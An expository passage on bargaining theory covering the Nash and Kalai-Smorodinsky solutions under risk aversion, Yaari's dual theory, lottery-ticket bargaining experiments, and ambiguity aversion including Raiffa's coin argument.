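Bastianello and LiCalzi interpret the product more directly, as the probability that both parties accept a proposal. Suppose a mediator knows how each party ranks the possible agreements but not how good an agreement must be for that party to accept it. The mediator estimates that the first party would accept a proposal with probability p₁ and the second with p₂. If the parties' acceptance thresholds are independent, both accept with probability p₁·p₂, and the mediator should propose the agreement that maximises this product.

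The parties need not have any preferences over lotteries. For example, suppose the mediator expects each party to accept its favourite policy with probability 1, the other party's favourite with probability 0.2, and C with probability 0.5. Then the probability that both parties accept is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.25 for C, so the mediator should propose C.

The product rule follows from four conditions on how the mediator ranks pairs of acceptance probabilities. Let V(p₁, p₂) be the value of such a pair.

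- The ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so V is linear when the mediator draws at random between two pairs.
- Certain acceptance by both parties is better than certain refusal by both. We can set these values at 1 and 0.
- If one party is sure to refuse, the other party's probability does not matter, so V(0, p₂) = V(p₁, 0) = 0.
- A party that accepts with probability p is equivalent to a draw in which it accepts for certain with probability p and otherwise refuses for certain.

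Applying the last condition to the first party gives V(p₁, p₂) = p₁·V(1, p₂) + (1 − p₁)·V(0, p₂) = p₁·V(1, p₂). Applying it to the second party gives V(1, p₂) = p₂, so V(p₁, p₂) = p₁·p₂. The derivation still assumes expected utility, but of a mediator who aims to maximise the chance of success, for whom the assumption is much easier to defend.

Independence is the more questionable assumption. If both parties tend to be conciliatory at the same time, their acceptances are positively related. In the extreme case, the chance of success is the smaller of p₁ and p₂, which gives the egalitarian solution. C then has a 50% chance and A still has 20%. If one party tends to become stubborn when the other is conciliatory, the chance of success can be as low as p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. This gives the relative utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the parties' normalised utilities.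 C then has no chance, and the mediator should propose A or B.

The product also has two older interpretations. Bastianello and LiCalzi report that Alvin Roth derived it in 1979 from parties who each choose a claim while treating the other's demand as random, although the two parties' expectations are then inconsistent. Walter Trockel suggested in 2008 that the product measures the set of utility pairs that are worse for both parties than the agreement, which is the area of a rectangle when disagreement is at (0, 0). The chance of success gives a negotiator a clearer reason to maximise the product than either of these interpretations does.

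A drawback of the mediator's rule is that it favours parties who are hard to satisfy. If one party accepts a share x of a dollar with probability x² and the other accepts a share y with probability y, the best proposal gives the first party 2/3 of the dollar. A party therefore has a reason to appear more demanding than it is. If several proposals tie for the highest chance of success, Bastianello and LiCalzi favour choosing among them at random, but would also allow the parties to settle the tie themselves.

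## Who gains when a bargainer is more averse to risk

A more risk-averse party usually gets less from Nash bargaining. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved this in 1981 for expected-utility parties who bargain over riskless agreements, such as divisions of a sum of money. The result can fail or reverse when the agreement is a lottery, or when the parties weight probabilities.

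Under expected utility, the more risk-averse of two parties has the more concave utility function. This party turns down every gamble that the other turns down, and some that the other would accept.

### Caution in dividing a dollar

Suppose that the first party's utility is the square root of its share of a dollar, the second party's utility is simply its share, and neither gets anything if they disagree. The Nash product is √x · (1 − x), where x is the first party's share. At the maximum, a small change in x raises one party's utility by the same fraction as it lowers the other's:

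1/(2x) = 1/(1 − x), so x = 1/3.

The first party gets 33 cents and the second 67. If both had linear utility, they would split the dollar equally, so risk aversion costs the first party about 17 cents.

The more risk-averse party gets less because the talks might break down. At an equal split of a dollar, one more cent would raise the second party's utility by 2%, so it would accept a breakdown risk of almost 2% to get it. Losing a cent would lower the more risk-averse first party's utility by only 1%, so it would resist only if the risk were below about 1%. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that risk aversion also hurts a bargainer under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives the first party 38 cents here.

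*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon 2016) shows that a party gets a worse deal if it is more averse to gambles over amounts no larger than the share it would otherwise have received, even if it is no more averse to other gambles. Greater aversion only to gambles among good results has no reliable effect. For example, a party with utility x/(x + 0.5) is more averse than the square-root party to any gamble in which every result is above 17 cents. Yet it gets 37 cents from the same opponent, compared with the square-root party's 33, because at a share of 33 cents another cent raises its utility by 1.8% and the square-root party's by only 1.5%. Rausser and Simon prove that however small the excluded range (here, results up to 17 cents), some party is more averse to gambles over all other results but does better against every opponent. A negotiator who knows that the other side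 avoids risky investments therefore knows little about how it will respond to a threat to end the talks.

### When the agreement is a lottery

Some agreements carry a risk of leaving a party worse off than no agreement would. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can then be an advantage, because a cautious party needs better terms to accept that risk.

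Suppose that two parties can agree only on a draw, and must bargain over each party's chance of winning it. We can set each party's utility at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and write d₁ and d₂ for their utilities from disagreement. The Nash solution then gives the first party a winning chance of

p = (1 + d₁ − d₂) / 2.

The next table applies this formula to three versions of the draw, each paying the winner $100. The first party again has square-root utility and the second has linear utility. If both had linear utility, their chances would be equal in every row.

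| Loser gets | Each party gets if they disagree | d₁ | d₂ | Cautious party's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $0 | −1 | −0.33 | 17% |
| $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| $0 | $25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 62.5% |

In the top row, even losing the draw is better than disagreement, so the cautious party fears breakdown more than the draw and accepts poor odds. In the bottom row, the cautious party can keep a safe $25 by refusing to take part, and it values that amount more highly than its opponent does. In the middle row, losing and disagreement are equally bad, so risk aversion makes no difference.

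The running example resembles the top row because each party prefers even its less favoured policy to having no AI system. If the first party becomes more risk-averse, with its utilities replaced by their square roots, the chance of policy A in the Nash solution falls from 50% to 22%. If the first party instead preferred having no system to policy B, greater risk aversion could raise the chance of A.

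Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, also considered risky disagreement points, such as a lawsuit that follows a failed negotiation. Suppose two parties can settle a dispute by dividing $100. If they go to court, legal costs use up $36, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining $64. The party with linear utility values the lawsuit at $32, but the more cautious party, with square-root utility, values it at only $16. The Nash settlement gives the cautious party $39, but it would have received $49 if disagreement had given each party $32 for certain. Most of its disadvantage here therefore comes from the risk of the lawsuit, which lowers the value of its alternative to settling.

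### Reversals in Yaari's dual theory

Without expected utility, it is uncertain whether a party gains or loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. *Bargaining solutions without the expected utility hypothesis* (Safra and Zilcha, 1993) extends the Nash solution to a wide family of preferences. For preferences that have a suitable utility function only locally, the method starts at the disagreement point, finds the best nearby agreement by Nash's criterion, and repeats the search from there until no further improvement is possible. In one of the paper's examples, a party loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

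Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, obtained definite results by considering only Yaari's dual theory, where all risk aversion comes from the weighting function. When two risk-averse parties can agree on any lottery over divisions of a dollar, the Nash solution splits the dollar equally, as in Dagan and colleagues' example, however risk-averse either party is.

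Two risk-loving parties prefer to draw lots for the whole dollar. Suppose their weighting functions are p^α₁ and p^α₂, where both exponents are below 1 and a smaller exponent means a greater love of risk. The Nash solution maximises p^α₁ · (1 − p)^α₂, so the first party wins with probability α₁/(α₁ + α₂). With exponents of ½ and ¼, the first party has a two-thirds chance of winning and the more risk-loving second party has one third. The second party already values an even chance of the dollar at 84 cents, so a slightly better chance increases its satisfaction proportionally little. Volij and Winter compare this to a tax, because a party that gets more value from any given lottery has to give up some of its chance to the other.

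The same mechanism hurts the cautious party under expected utility. The party with square-root utility gets a lot of value from a small amount of money and has to accept a smaller amount. The two theories therefore have opposite implications for when risk attitudes matter.

| Theory | Both parties risk-averse | Both parties risk-loving |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A definite split, with less for the more risk-averse party | An even draw for the whole dollar, however risk-loving they are |
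| Yaari's dual theory | An equal split, however risk-averse they are | A draw for the whole dollar, with a lower chance for the more risk-loving party |

Volij and Winter find the expected utility results odd, since attitudes to risk affect the outcome when the agreement is certain but not when it is a lottery. Roth's usual explanation is that each party faces a "strategic risk" that the talks will fail, but Nash's model includes no probability of failure. Under the dual theory, risk attitudes affect the Nash solution only when the agreement is random, so this difficulty does not arise.

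The strategic risk matters if we model the talks explicitly. When parties take turns making offers and dislike delay, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient, so risk-averse parties in the dual theory still split the dollar equally. Suppose instead that after each rejection the talks continue with probability δ and otherwise end. A share x agreed after n rejections is then worth x · δ^(nα) to a party with weighting function p^α. Raising this to the power 1/α preserves the party's ranking of such prospects and gives x^(1/α) · δⁿ, the expected utility of a party with utility function x^(1/α). A party with α = 2 therefore bargains as if it had square-root utility. Against a party with α = 1, its share approaches one third as the risk of breakdown becomes small.

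The ordinal Nash solution gives the same unequal division. Under expected utility, the game with delay and the game with a risk of breakdown are equivalent.

Other bargaining models also give mixed results. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each party chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. The more risk-averse party gets a smaller share. An earlier model by Osborne treats bargaining as a war of attrition between parties unsure of each other's preferences. In that model, a party may lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, and may want to seem more risk-averse than it is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that risk aversion can raise a party's payoff even under expected utility and with full information, if the parties discount the future at a constant rate.

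### Curved utility and pessimism about probabilities

A rank-dependent party can be risk-averse because its utility function is concave, its weighting function is convex, or both. In *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems*, Köbberling and Peters (2003) call the first source utility risk aversion and the second probabilistic risk aversion. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in a large class of problems, a party benefits if its opponent has more utility risk aversion and suffers if its opponent has more probabilistic risk aversion.

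The effect of risk aversion differs between splitting a dollar and drawing lots for a prize that the parties cannot divide. If the first party has square-root utility, it gets 38 cents of the dollar, the share x at which √x = 1 − x and both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. If the parties instead draw lots, the loser gets nothing, and the first party has the weighting function w(p) = p², then by the same rule its chance of winning is the p at which p² = 1 − p, which is 62%.

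A party with concave utility is fairly satisfied with a modest share, so equalising the two fractions requires giving it less. A pessimist gets little satisfaction from a modest chance, so it needs a larger one to reach the same fraction as the other party. The pessimist gets this larger chance only if the agreement is a lottery. If the parties could divide the prize like money, the pessimist would have no reason to bargain over chances. Its pessimism could still hurt it when the lottery is the threat rather than the agreement.

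Köbberling and Peters point out that these effects give parties a reason to misrepresent their preferences. A party gains by pretending to distrust long odds when bargaining over a lottery, and by hiding any concavity in its utility when dividing money.

The Nash solution is less regular, because greater pessimism in one party can either hurt or help the other. The running example shows how if we leave out policy C and, to avoid ties, slightly lower the second party's utility for policy A to 0.19. The second party maximises expected utility, while the first becomes steadily more pessimistic.

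| First party's weighting function | Chance of A in the Nash solution | Chance of A in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| w(p) = p | 49% | 50% |
| w(p) = p² | 70% | 61% |
| w(p) = p³ | 84% | 68% |
| w(p) = p⁴ | 0% | 72% |

At first, pessimism improves the first party's odds under both solutions. But with w(p) = p⁴, the first party places so little value on anything short of near certainty that no draw has a Nash product as high as policy B, so the Nash solution jumps to B, the policy that party likes least. The jump is possible because the feasible set is not convex. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still changes smoothly, which makes it easier to predict who will gain from a change in attitudes.

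### When one party bears a new risk

A party can also gain from facing more risk while its preferences stay the same. In *Prudence in Bargaining*, White studies what happens when one party's payoff from an agreement becomes uncertain, as when one business partner receives a fixed fee and the other keeps whatever profit remains. White finds that a risk-averse party typically negotiates a larger payment when its payoff is risky, and that the increase can more than compensate for the risk.

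Suppose that two parties divide $100, with the first again having square-root utility and the second linear utility. The first party gets $33 if there is no risk. Now suppose that after an agreement, a coin toss either adds $30 to the first party's payoff or takes $30 away. If its agreed share is x, the condition for the Nash solution becomes

1 / (2√(x² − 30²)) = 1 / (100 − x),

which gives about $42. The first party ends up with either $72 or $12. This gamble is as good for it as a certain $35, so it is better off than it was without the risk.

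The coin toss makes another dollar more valuable on average, because the dollar would matter a lot if the first party ended up with only $12. The first party therefore holds out longer for a better share. White compares this to precautionary saving, in which people save more when their future income is uncertain. Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, add that a party's aversion to a gamble of fixed size should fall as the party gets richer if it is to prefer the risky version. Square-root utility has this property. The effect also depends on the first party facing the risk only if the parties agree. If it faced the same coin toss after a breakdown, its disagreement point would change too, and this calculation would no longer apply.

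### Bargaining over lottery tickets

To test these theories, experimenters need to know participants' utilities, which are hard to observe. In an early experiment in 1975, Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen treated money as utility. They asked pairs of students to divide 60 poker chips worth 1 cent each to one student and 2 cents each to the other. Nash's invariance axiom requires 30 chips each, because changing the value of one student's chips only rescales that student's utility. All ten pairs chose 40 and 20, which gave each student 40 cents.

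Roth and Michael Malouf introduced a method that does not require utility to be linear in money. In a binary lottery game, the parties divide 100 lottery tickets. A party with 40 tickets has a 40% chance of winning its own prize, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing. As in de Clippel's elementary problems, each party has only two possible results, so if it maximises expected utility, its utility is its share of the tickets. The Nash solution therefore divides the tickets equally, even when the prizes differ.

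Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe their 1979 experiment, in which participants bargained over lottery tickets anonymously by computer. In one game, with prizes of $1.25 and $3.75, the two shares of tickets differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points when each participant knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes, the party with the smaller prize got about 35 points more than the other. Equal expected winnings would have required a gap of 50 points, so many pairs settled between equal chances and equal expected winnings. When both prizes were $1, limiting one party to 60 tickets hardly changed the result, as independence of irrelevant alternatives predicts.

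The utilities were the same in both conditions, so a theory that uses only utilities cannot explain the difference. The result also supports Roemer's intuition about the silver dollar and the Rolls-Royce, although the prizes were much smaller.

*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews two follow-ups. In the first, the experimenters stated prizes in chips and told participants how many chips the other could win, but not what the chips were worth. The parties still divided the tickets about equally, whereas information about money changed the agreements. In the second, with prizes of $20 and $5, the agreements depended mainly on whether the party with the $5 prize knew both prizes. Roth and Schoumaker then manipulated what participants expected of their opponents and found that different expectations led to different, stable agreements. They conclude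 that beliefs about what the other side will accept influence the outcome separately from preferences.

### Testing the effect of risk aversion

If losing the draw and disagreement both give nothing, risk aversion should make no difference, as in the middle row of the earlier table. To detect an effect, experimenters have to vary the gap between these two payoffs. In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) used three experiments to test the prediction that risk aversion is a disadvantage unless the agreement might turn out worse than disagreement. The results supported the prediction, although the effects may have been smaller than those of focal points, such as equal shares, in earlier experiments. In a 1985 working paper on the same research, the researchers called the confirmation modest.

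We cannot tell from the experiments whether expected utility or the dual theory describes bargainers better. Volij and Winter note that the talks had a strict deadline, so anyone who rejected a late offer risked getting no agreement. Both theories predict that risk aversion is a disadvantage when talks may break down. To distinguish the theories, an experiment would have to make delay the only penalty for refusing an offer, because the dual theory then predicts that risk-averse parties will divide money equally.

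Lottery tickets raise another difficulty. If participants prefer a higher chance of the prize and multiply probabilities correctly, they should be risk-neutral in tickets, because 50 tickets for certain and an even chance of 100 tickets both give a 50% chance of the prize. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, tested this by paying one group in tickets and another in money for the same kinds of lottery tasks. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality, and the gap widened when participants could easily look up the expected values. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, found that in some tasks fewer than half of participants behaved as if risk-neutral.

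*Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* provides contrary evidence, reporting a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality in a very simple version of the procedure. The theory requires more than this shift, because it needs each ticket to add the same amount to a participant's utility.

This weakens some conclusions from the bargaining experiments more than others. Roth and Malouf's finding about information still holds, because they compared games with the same tickets and prizes, and a participant's attitude to tickets should not depend on whether the other party's prize is known. The nearly equal divisions among participants who knew only their own prize are weaker evidence for Nash's theory, because if cautious people were equally common in both roles, their losses would cancel out in the averages.

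Equal divisions are also poor evidence that the parties maximise expected utility. A party that multiplies probabilities prefers a chance q of x tickets to y tickets for certain whenever qx is greater than y, whatever its weighting function. The ordinal Nash solution therefore predicts an equal division of tickets between any two such parties, however pessimistic they are. Participants who treat tickets like money, as many in the payment experiments may have done, could instead bargain with the caution that the tickets were supposed to remove.

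## Ambiguity-averse parties and unknown odds

The lotteries so far had known probabilities, even if some parties weighted them in unusual ways. But many agreements depend on events whose odds nobody knows. An employer and a union might link wages to the state of the economy in three years, although neither can reliably estimate the probability of a recession. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. Many people dislike it more than known risk, and theories of this dislike differ on whether tossing a coin can relieve it.

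### Ellsberg's two urns

*Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) describes a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown ratio. A bet on a colour pays 1 if someone draws a ball of that colour and nothing otherwise. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they strictly prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. Many laboratory experiments have confirmed this pattern.

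No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain these choices. If that probability is p, someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red must think p is less than ½. The same preference for black requires 1 − p to be less than ½, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 1. A weighting function w does not help either, because w(p) and w(1 − p) would both have to be smaller than w(½). At least one of p and 1 − p is ½ or more, and w never falls as the probability rises.

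### Two ways to value an unknown chance

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility. A party considers a set of probability distributions, calculates an agreement's expected utility under each, and uses the lowest result. Suppose a party thinks the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet on red or on black is then worth 0.3, while a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5. An agreement that gives the party 0.8 if the ball is red and 0.4 if it is black is worth 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

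Schmeidler's own theory, Choquet expected utility, uses a capacity in place of probabilities. A capacity μ gives every event a number between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than a narrower event that it includes. Unlike probabilities, the numbers for separate events need not add up. To value an agreement, the party orders the states from worst to best and calculates the Choquet integral:

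V = Σ (uₖ − uₖ₋₁) · μ(states k to K), with u₀ = 0.

Here K is the number of states and uₖ is the utility in the kth worst state. With two states, the party's value is the utility in the worse state plus the extra utility in the better state multiplied by the better state's capacity. If red and black each have a capacity of 0.3, the agreement above is worth 0.4 + (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.52, the same as before. Rank-dependent utility is the special case in which an event's capacity is w applied to its known probability.

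The two theories agree here because the capacity is convex. With two states, convexity means the capacities of the states sum to at most 1. In general, it requires μ(E) + μ(F) ≤ μ(E or F) + μ(E and F) for any events E and F. Schmeidler proved that a party with a convex capacity behaves like a maxmin party who considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least its capacity. Here, those are the distributions with a chance of red between 0.3 and 0.7.

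### Agreements that depend on the state

*Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining* (Driesen, Lombardi and Peters, 2016) studies parties who divide one unit of a good and can agree on a different division for each state of the world. Each party cares only about its own share and has a concave utility function.

Even parties that maximise expected utility can benefit from making the division depend on the state if their beliefs differ. Suppose both have linear utility. If they agree on the probabilities, this adds nothing, and they split the good equally. But if the first party is 99% sure of state 1 and the second is 99% sure of state 2, each can take the whole good in the state it expects. Each then has an expected utility of 0.99 instead of 0.5.

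Driesen and colleagues prove that any difference in beliefs enlarges the feasible set. From an efficient division, the parties can move a little of the good to the first party in a state that it considers more likely than the second party does. If they shared beliefs, the first party's gain and the second's loss would roughly cancel under suitable utility weights. When their beliefs differ, the first party assigns its gain a higher probability than the second assigns its loss, so the new agreement lies outside the old set. The parties are in effect betting against each other, and at least one of them is mistaken about the odds. In the example, one will end up with nothing, so the extra utility exists only in their expectations.

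### When the feasible set is convex

Ambiguity-averse parties are less willing to bet. If both assign a capacity of 0.3 to each of two states, an agreement that gives one party everything in state 1 and the other everything in state 2 is worth only 0.3 to each, so both prefer an equal split.

For parties like these, the feasible set is convex. Driesen and colleagues prove this for any convex capacities by averaging two agreements state by state. If one agreement gives a party 80% of the good in state 1 and another gives it 20%, the average gives it 50%. The proof then has three steps:

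1. Because its capacity is convex, the party values the averaged agreement by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution it considers.
2. Because its utility is concave, this value is at least the average of the two original agreements' expected utilities under the same distribution.
3. Each original agreement is worth at least as much under this distribution as under its own least favourable one. The averaged agreement is therefore at least as good as the average of the two original values.

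This holds for every party, and the parties can throw away any surplus to reach the exact midpoint.

If the capacities are not convex, the result can fail. Suppose both parties have linear utility and a capacity of 0.9 for state 1 and 0.5 for state 2. These add up to 1.4, so the parties overweight whatever they stand to win. If the first party takes everything in state 1 and the second everything in state 2, the utilities are (0.9, 0.5), and the reverse agreement gives (0.5, 0.9). The midpoint is (0.7, 0.7), but averaging the two agreements gives each party half of the good in both states, which is worth only 0.5. No other agreement reaches the midpoint either. The two original agreements tie for the largest Nash product, 0.45, much as policies A and B tied for the pessimists when C was unavailable. Convex capacities are sufficient for a convex feasible set but not necessary. Driesen and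 colleagues give an example in which two parties with capacities of 3/4 and 3/5, in opposite states, still have a convex feasible set.

The proof works by averaging the parties' shares of a divisible good, not by drawing lots, so it does not carry over to indivisible policies, even when the capacities are convex. In the running example, the parties could agree to use policy A in state 1 and policy B in state 2. With capacities of 0.3, this agreement is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 to each party, which is less than the 0.5 each gets from the compromise C and the 0.6 each would have on the straight line between A and B.

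Driesen and colleagues suggest that their model can cover other sets of agreements "with some modifications". For separate policies, the obvious modification is to draw lots between them within each state. The proof then works only if the parties value draws with known odds by expected utility, and many of the parties in earlier sections did not.

### Who gains from ambiguity aversion

A party becomes more ambiguity-averse when it assigns lower capacities to uncertain events. Every agreement that depends on the state is then worth no more to it than before, so the feasible set shrinks. Greater risk aversion enlarges the feasible set in this model, because if we fix the utility of getting nothing at 0 and of getting everything at 1, a more concave utility function raises the utility of every share in between.

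The consequences are simplest for monotonic solutions, under which no party loses when the feasible set grows. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is monotonic in these problems. Driesen and colleagues show that under any monotonic solution, the other parties do no better when one party becomes more ambiguity averse, and no worse when it becomes more risk averse. Köbberling and Peters had found the same contrast between pessimism about known probabilities and concave utility. An ambiguity-averse party, like a pessimistic one, is hard to satisfy with an uncertain promise.

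The Nash solution can reverse both effects. In the first example, there are three states and both parties have linear utility. The first party gives a capacity of 1/4 to state 1, 3/4 to "state 2 or 3" and 1/2 to every other event that is neither impossible nor certain. The second party's capacity is the same with states 1 and 3 swapped. In the Nash solution, the second party gets everything in state 1, the first gets everything in state 3, and they split the good equally in state 2. Each has a utility of 5/8.

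Now suppose the first party lowers the capacity it assigns to "state 2 or 3" to 5/8. The Nash solution then gives the second party everything in state 2 as well. The second party's utility rises to 3/4, and the first party's falls to 1/2. With its new capacity, the first party would have valued the original agreement at 9/16, so its greater ambiguity aversion leaves it worse off even by its new preferences. With linear utility and convex capacities, this reversal needs at least three states.

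The second example has two states and ordinary probabilities. The first party thinks the states equally likely, the second gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, and both have linear utility. The Nash solution gives the first party everything in state 1 and the second everything in state 2, for utilities of 1/2 and 3/4. The first party then becomes more risk-averse, with a utility function whose slope is 1.5 for shares up to one third and 0.75 after that. It now gains more utility from a small share in state 2, where it had nothing. The new Nash solution gives it one sixth of the good in that state, and the second party's utility falls to 5/8.

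| Change in the first party | Second party's utility, Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | Second party's utility, Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| More ambiguity-averse | Falls from 0.625 to 0.60 | Rises from 0.625 to 0.75 |
| More risk-averse | Rises from 0.60 to 0.625 | Falls from 0.75 to 0.625 |

In the second row's example, both parties maximise expected utility but hold different beliefs. The agreement is therefore a gamble for each of them, and the classic result that risk aversion hurts a bargainer no longer holds.

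### Insurance against an unknown risk

In these examples the parties get nothing if they fail to agree, so ambiguity affects only the value of an agreement. In a negotiation over insurance, however, the owner faces unknown odds if the parties fail to agree.

Suppose a flood would destroy a building worth $100,000. The owner has linear utility and maxmin preferences and thinks the chance of a flood is between 10% and 30%. The insurer has studied the area and is confident the chance is 20%. Without insurance, the owner values the building at $70,000. The owner will pay up to $30,000 for full cover, the insurer needs at least $20,000, and the Nash solution is a premium of $25,000. If the owner becomes more ambiguity-averse and considers chances up to 40%, the owner values the uninsured building at $60,000 and the premium rises to $30,000.

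Greater ambiguity aversion in the owner helps the insurer, because it lowers the owner's disagreement point instead of the value of the agreement. The opposite happens when the parties divide a good. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same premiums.

Ambiguity can also prevent a sale. If the insurer also has maxmin preferences and considers the same range of 10% to 30%, it will demand at least $30,000, which is the most the owner will pay.

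### Raiffa's coin

Soon after Ellsberg's paper appeared, Howard Raiffa argued that the unknown urn is as good as the known one for anyone who can choose which colour to bet on. They can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. Whatever colour is drawn, the coin gives them an even chance of having bet on it.

The same argument applies to policies. For this part, suppose that policy A is worth 1 to a party in state 1 and nothing in state 2, that policy B is worth 1 in state 2 and nothing in state 1, and that nobody knows anything about the probabilities. A maxmin party considers every distribution, including those in which its policy is certain to fail, so it values A at 0 and B at 0. The value of an even draw between them depends on the order in which the party thinks about the two uncertainties:

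- If it treats the coin as resolved after the state, it sees an even chance of success in state 1 and an even chance in state 2. The draw is worth ½.
- If it treats the coin as resolved before the state, it sees that heads will leave it with A and tails with B. Each is worth 0, so the draw is worth 0.

Raiffa assumed the first of these views. Saito considers both legitimate, and suggests that the second makes more sense for someone who thinks the colour of the ball is settled only after the toss. He also argues against Raiffa that Ellsberg's subjects could not choose their colour freely when they compared the urns, so they had nothing to randomise. He adds that they might be unable to commit to the coin's result, since someone who slightly prefers red may ignore the coin if it selects black.

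Commitment is harder for a party that values the draw at ½, because once the coin has fallen the party holds a policy worth 0 and would rather toss again. Bade (2016) studies ambiguity-averse people who carry out their best plans unless those plans involve randomising. The preferences of dynamically consistent people do not change in this way as they learn more. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey showed in *Randomization and dynamic consistency* (2015) that such people must be indifferent to a coin tossed before the state is determined, but can strictly prefer one tossed afterwards.

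### Theories of the coin's effect

Part of the disagreement comes from how theorists model a coin toss. In the framework of Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, each state leads to a lottery with known odds, so the coin is tossed after the state is determined. In Leonard Savage's framework, a complete description of the world includes how the coin lands, so there are four states, one for each combination of the coin and the original state. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, show that people with non-additive beliefs may strictly prefer to randomise in the first framework. In the second, they are indifferent to randomising unless they strictly prefer one randomising device to another with the same odds. Raiffa's advice therefore depends on which framework is used.

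Saito allows for both views with a parameter δ, which expresses how far a person believes that randomising removes ambiguity. A draw is worth

δ × (its value if the coin is resolved after the state) + (1 − δ) × (its value if the coin is resolved before).

In the example with two policies, this is δ/2. Raiffa's argument is the case δ = 1. In Ellsberg's experiment, a person who can choose the colour will pay less to avoid the unknown urn as δ rises, and nothing at δ = 1, however ambiguity-averse they are.

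The value of δ can determine whether two parties reach an agreement. Suppose both value policies A and B in the way just described, and each can count on a utility of 0.3 if they don't agree. They have no conflict of interest, but neither will accept A or B alone. They will accept a coin toss if δ is above 0.6 for both, and otherwise the negotiation fails.

*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) explains how a coin might remove only part of the ambiguity. In its model, a person believes that nature has already chosen a scenario, which is a set of possible probability distributions, and will choose one distribution from that set after the person acts. The coin can hedge against the first choice but not the second. Suppose the probability of state 1 is between 0 and 0.6 in one scenario and between 0.4 and 1 in the other. Policies A and B are still worth 0 each when the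 person assumes the worst. In the first scenario, A is worth 0 at worst and B is worth 0.4, so the draw is worth 0.2. In the second scenario, the values of A and B are swapped, and the draw is still worth 0.2. This value lies between the two extreme answers, and it depends on how the unknown odds come about as well as on how little the person knows about them.

Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, build a theory in which the coin always comes first. They consider a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if it lands tails and the ball is black. If each colour has a capacity of α, the bet is worth $5 when the coin comes last and $10α when it comes first. With α = 0, the bet is worth $5 or $0, which is ten times the corresponding value of the draw between policies.

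In Monet and Vergopoulos's theory, people dislike letting an ambiguous event decide which of two equally good known lotteries they get, and they do not value a coin as a hedge. The theory therefore allows more ambiguity aversion than Schmeidler's, and more failures to trade. If α is 0.3, a person with linear utility will pay at most $3 for the $10 bet, will take the opposite side for at least $7, and will not trade at prices in between. If the coin toss came after the ambiguous event, both prices would be $5. Monet and Vergopoulos consider the two orders equally plausible in general and concede that a complete theory should leave room for people who do use the coin as a hedge.

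Ambiguity aversion affects the feasible set less than pessimism about known odds does. When δ is between 0 and 1, an ambiguity-averse party values an even draw between two agreements at exactly their average if it treats the coin as coming before the state, and at the average or possibly more otherwise. The frontier is therefore straight or bulges outwards, and mixing keeps the set convex. The order has the opposite effect for the two parties with capacities of 0.9 and 0.5, who like ambiguity. A coin tossed before the state gives them the missing midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), while a coin tossed within each state gives them only (0.5, 0.5).

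Some ambiguity-averse people may dislike randomising. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, represents them with a negative δ, and Akita and Nakamura, in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, study people who dislike randomising before the state is settled. Such people can value a draw between two agreements at less than the average of the two, and the frontier can bend inward, as it did for the pessimists.

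### Do people use the coin?

In an experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler, which Saito discusses, 17 of 35 ambiguity-averse participants were indifferent to a coin toss held before the state was resolved. Some of the others liked the toss and some disliked it, so no single value of δ describes everyone.

In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) tested whether the order of events matters. More than 400 participants chose between two bags of two chips each. A winning bet paid €10 on the bag with one red and one blue chip, and €10.20 on the bag with an unknown mixture, so anyone who chose the known bag gave up a slightly larger prize to avoid ambiguity. When participants picked a colour and made a single choice, about 50% chose the known bag.

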